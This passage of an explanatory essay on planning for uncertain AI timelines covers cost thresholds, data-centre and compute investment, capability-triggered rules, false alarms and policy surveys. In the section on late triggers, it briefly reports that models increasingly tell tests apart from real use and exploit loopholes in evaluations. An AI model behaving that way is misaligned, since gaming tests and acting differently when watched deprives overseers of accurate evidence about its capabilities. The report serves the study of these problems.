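Suppose a government wants emergency plans in place before some AI milestone. Each year that the plans sit unused costs a, and each year that the country lacks them after the milestone costs b. Moving the target one year later saves a if the milestone hasn't happened yet and costs b if it has. These balance at the date by which the chance of the milestone is

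a ÷ (a + b)

The median date is therefore the right target only if a and b are equal. If being a year late is four times as bad as being a year early, the government should aim for the date by which the milestone has a 20% chance of being reached. For Ana, the invented forecaster who expected about a decade of steady work, that date is 2032. Ben has the same median date, 2036, but he gives the milestone a 30% chance by 2029, so he would want the plans ready before then. If being early were four times as bad as being late, Ana would aim for 2040 and Ben for some time after 2050.

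### The value of waiting

Investors can sometimes avoid choosing a date by waiting for demand to appear. The $100 million data centre in the earlier example gains $31 million if demand is immediate and loses $21 million if it comes two years late. If the two cases are equally likely, building now earns an average of about $5 million. A company that builds only when demand appears makes $31 million in the first case. In the second, it makes the same $31 million two years later, which is worth $25 million today. Its average is $28 million, so being able to wait is worth $23 million.

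This assumes that the company can build a data centre overnight. If construction takes two years, a company that waits for customers before building will open two years after they arrive, and rivals who built early may already have signed many of them. The table shows each plan's value in millions of dollars, as of the day a data centre would open if construction started now.

| Plan | Demand on time | Demand two years late | Average |
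|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +31 | −21 | +5 |
| Wait, with instant construction | +31 | +25 | +28 |
| Wait, with two years' construction | +25 | +21 | +23 |
| The same, but rivals cut income by 20% | +4 | +3 | +3 |
| Buildings and power now, chips when demand appears | +31 | +18 | +24 |

If slow construction is the only drawback of waiting, waiting is still far better than building now. Competition makes it the worse choice, because losing a fifth of yearly income to rivals wipes out most of the latecomer's profit. If rivals took a quarter of that income, the latecomer would lose money and shouldn't build.

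A company without rivals should build everything now, rather than wait, only if it is at least 89% sure that demand will come on time. A company whose rivals cut its income by 20% needs to be only 48% sure. Two companies with the same forecast can therefore reasonably make opposite choices if only one of them has rivals.

The last plan is to pay for buildings and power first and buy chips once customers appear. Buildings and power make up about 42% of the total at the costs Lee and Greenbaum use. A company that follows this plan can open on time in either case and has no chips aging while it waits, but it must be able to get chips quickly, which is hardest in a shortage.

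### Buying computing power a year too soon

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a much larger version of this problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Amodei had a hunch that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, so Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy as much computing power as it could.

Amodei replied that he was much less certain about when customers would pay for the technology. Once it arrived, trillions of dollars of revenue might take one year, two years or, at a stretch, five. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so the company would have to order computing capacity long before it knew when the revenue would come. He put the commitment at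 $1 trillion a year for five years.

If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion, "no force on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He had therefore bought enough for strong growth, but not for tenfold growth.

Patel pointed out that a rival might buy the full amount. Amodei accepted that the rival would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, it loses $25 billion, though it can use the spare computing for research. If they want 50% more, its profit rises to $125 billion, but it has only half as much computing left for research.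 Ordering far too much can destroy the company rather than just slow it down, as ordering too little does.

Amodei has an interest in presenting lower spending as prudence, and Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's caution with the hundreds of billions that hyperscalers were committing. So far a larger order would have looked fine, because Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September, ahead of the roughly $50 billion that tenfold growth implied by then. But the dangerous part of the bet was about the end of 2027.

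Patel also suggested that Anthropic's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei said this wasn't his view and that he found it hard to see how such revenue wouldn't arrive before 2030. When one bad year can bankrupt a company, its orders are weak evidence of when its leaders expect the revenue to arrive.

### Debt and long contracts

A company that pays cash for the $100 million data centre can survive a two-year delay in demand. If it instead borrows $80 million at 8% and repays the loan over six years, it pays about $17 million a year. Its yearly income of $30 million easily covers those payments if demand is immediate. If demand is two years late, it must pay about $35 million before it has any customers.

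Debt can turn a forecast that is right but early into a total loss. If the data centre's owner can't pay what it owes, the lender takes the data centre, and the owner loses the remaining four years of income, by then worth $95 million. Aschenbrenner's fund had the same problem when it had to sell shares just before they recovered.

Long power contracts increase the risk. Suppose $3 million of the data centre's yearly running costs is for electricity, and the company has agreed to pay it for 15 years whether or not it uses the power. Two idle years raise the loss from $21 million to about $27 million. If the company gives up when the chips wear out after six years, the other nine years of payments bring the loss to $36 million. The loss would be smaller if the company could resell the power. Where power is scarce, the contract may still be worth signing, but the company should count it as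 part of the bet on the date.

### When preparing pays

Governments often can't wait until AI arrives to prepare, because preparations take years. Suppose preparing costs $10 billion and being caught unprepared costs $200 billion. Preparing now is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance (10 ÷ 200) that AI will arrive after preparations started now would be finished, but before preparations started later would be.

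If the work takes three years, a government that starts at the end of 2026 will be ready at the end of 2029, and one that starts three years later will be ready at the end of 2032. Ana sees a 15% chance that the milestone falls between those dates and Ben sees 10%, so both should start now. So should someone whose median date is 2060 but who gives those three years a 6% chance. Their disagreement about the median date doesn't change the decision.

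The median LEAP expert's answers imply a 50% chance of AGI only by the later 2050s, but still about a 20% chance by 2039. So that expert and a Metaculus user whose median is 2033 may well agree on preparations that take several years.

Ana and Ben will disagree when the threshold falls between their estimates. If preparing costs 25 instead of 10, the threshold is 12.5%, so Ana would start and Ben would wait. Ben's reason is that AI may come too soon for a three-year project to help, so he should put more effort into measures that take months. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise starting with whatever governments can do quickly, because many preparations will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

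The loss from being unprepared is the least reliable number in this calculation. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any precaution by assuming a large enough disaster. With a loss of 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The harms of precaution are also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research that a bad rule discouraged or the small companies that couldn't afford to comply.

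The threshold also depends on how much of the loss the preparations would prevent. If they would prevent only a tenth of it, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. The threshold is lower if waiting saves less than the full 10. Waiting saves the full 10 only if the country might never need the preparations or would have to redo them. If it will eventually need the same ones, waiting three years at 3% interest saves less than 1, and the threshold falls from 5% to below 0.5%.

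### The evidence dilemma

These calculations require a probability, and for many risks from AI there is little evidence to base one on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with advisers from over 30 countries. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also said that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be too late to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the same dilemma for a state government.

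Part of the delay in getting evidence is scientific, because researchers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer, and its test results don't reliably predict how it will behave in use. But AI companies already have some of the evidence, such as what they trained a model on and how it did in internal tests. Governments could get that evidence sooner by requiring companies to share it.

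Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that such requirements should come first. They point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. This history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is always wrong. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on this history. They list 15 goals for rules that would help people identify and study AI risks, and find that seven governments, including the US, the EU and China, could do substantially more to meet them.

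Evidence can be worth paying for, as the earlier numbers show. Suppose a government thinks the chance that preparing would prevent the loss is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average is 4%, so it doesn't prepare, and its expected loss is 8. If a testing programme could show which figure is right, the government would prepare only in the 7% case, and its expected cost would fall to 6. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 2 for the programme, even though it wouldn't yet pay 10 to prepare.

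### Rules triggered by measured capabilities

Governments and companies can also agree now on what they will do if AI reaches a stated level, without having to forecast when it will. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then commitments" of this kind. For example, a developer that finds a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons must tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

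In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which rely on commitments that take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. Several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so weak evidence leads to more caution.

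It is still uncertain how well the frameworks work. They are mostly voluntary and have no standardised outside audits, and few set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, as aviation and nuclear rules do. The thresholds have also proved hard to apply. According to AINews, Anthropic had hoped they would make it clear to the whole industry when to act, but it now describes a "zone of ambiguity". A model may pass the available tests of biological knowledge without providing strong evidence that it is dangerous. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards in its recommendations for the industry.

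Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should depend on what a model can do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Labour policies can be tied to measured job losses. Support for research shouldn't depend on forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

### False alarms

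A trigger can produce many false alarms even if the test behind it is quite accurate. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 16% chance of being dangerous.

The more drastic the response, the more accurate the alarm needs to be. If a missed danger costs 200 and the response costs 10, responding is worthwhile above a 5% chance of danger, so the alarm's 16% is enough. If the response costs 40, the threshold is 20% and the same alarm doesn't justify it.

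A US bill proposes a drastic response but is vague about what would trigger it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, describes a ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

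Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. That seems a fair criticism of the definition, since the summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a "broad range". It is a weaker criticism of using a capability trigger at all, because Congress could define the trigger more precisely.

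Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. One reason to treat the two differently is that, if the alarm turns out to be false, a pause with an end date delays progress by a few years, while a permanent ban keeps adding to the delay until Congress repeals it.

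### Triggers that come too late

The opposite danger is responding too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Major laws also usually take years to pass and implement.

Suppose a measured ability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of time horizons. If safeguards take a year to build, work has to start three doublings early, when AI is at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the response requires a new law that takes three years, work has to start nine doublings early, at about a five-hundredth of that level. Hardly anyone would recognise the danger that early, so it makes more sense to pass the law in advance and specify in it what would trigger its requirements.

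Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of plans in which an AI milestone automatically triggers a set response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They prefer to reassess a plan when a milestone is reached, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or doing more than half of AI research. Even these milestones are open to dispute, because AI can handle much longer projects when the results are easy to check.

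But if a milestone leads only to a reassessment, officials can easily ignore it. A reasonable compromise is to make minor, temporary responses automatic, such as extra testing or a short delay before release, and leave decisions about major ones to people who can consider the circumstances.

### Rules that outlast the technology

Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Regulators can check that amount easily, and for a while it was a fairly good guide to capability. Developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such thresholds. A model just under the threshold could be more capable than an older one above it.

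Better algorithms also make a fixed limit on computing go out of date. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer can reach that ability two years later with an eighth of the computing. A regulator could lower the limit each year, but the rule would then cover many harmless models. Testing abilities directly avoids this, though the tests go out of date as well. Any fixed number in a rule should probably expire unless someone renews it.

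### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter greatly. Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios for AI up to 2030, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that range from stagnation to faster progress.

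A planner can then compare policies across scenarios. These costs are invented:

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 0 | 30 | 200 |
| Hire testers and write emergency plans | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Impose full controls now | 50 | 30 | 40 |

One way to choose is to limit regret, meaning how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the scenario that occurs. Doing nothing could cost 160 more than the best choice, and full controls could cost 50 more. Testers and plans would cost at most 40 more, so they are the best choice by this method, which doesn't require estimating any probabilities. Its serious weakness is that it gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so the choice of scenarios can decide the result.

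Sarma and colleagues list measures that should help whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050: technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Bengio and colleagues add stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures are good choices mainly because they are fairly cheap and don't assume a particular kind of AI. But they still cost money, and people can easily claim that a project they already wanted is useful under any date. Other choices depend more on the date, such as adopting strict safety rules for the next few years, which makes much more sense if AGI is close, or postponing policies for workers, which makes sense only if it isn't.

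### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked the respondents in their growth survey about six possible US policies. The table shows the share in favour of each.

| Policy | Paid for by | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | Small payroll tax | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Better unemployment insurance: 75% of the old salary for up to 18 months | Higher employer payroll tax | 62.3% | 64.0% |
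| "Manhattan Project for AI": about $120 billion a year to speed up AI | 0.7% value-added tax | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 15% value-added tax | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on computing: $50 per megawatt-hour for heavy AI users, paid out to consumers | – | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour | 0.5% value-added tax | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The public supports the broad programmes much more than economists do, especially the job guarantee. Economists expected the guarantee to raise the share of adults in the labour force more than any other policy, by one percentage point in 2030, or two if AI progress is rapid. They expected a basic income to lower that share by two points. Most economists still opposed the guarantee, and many of those opposed doubted that the government would find productive work for people.

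Of the policies on the list, economists thought a Manhattan Project for AI would raise growth the most, by 0.3 percentage points a year, but only 21% of superforecasters supported it. It is the only one meant to make advanced AI arrive sooner, so a government that adopted it would have to move up its other preparations.

Karger and colleagues asked about support without specifying how fast AI would progress, so the answers don't show what people would want in an emergency. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did.

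Retraining and better unemployment insurance are the only two policies with majority support among economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They also suit an unknown date, because they help people when they lose their jobs, whether that happens in 2028 or 2045. But Congress has to create them, and Sarma and colleagues expect passing the laws and setting up the programs to take years. Economists saw only a 10% chance that the US would adopt the unemployment policy or something similar by the end of 2026. Some respondents thought governments wouldn't act until AI had caused more disruption, which would leave the first people to lose their jobs without the new support.
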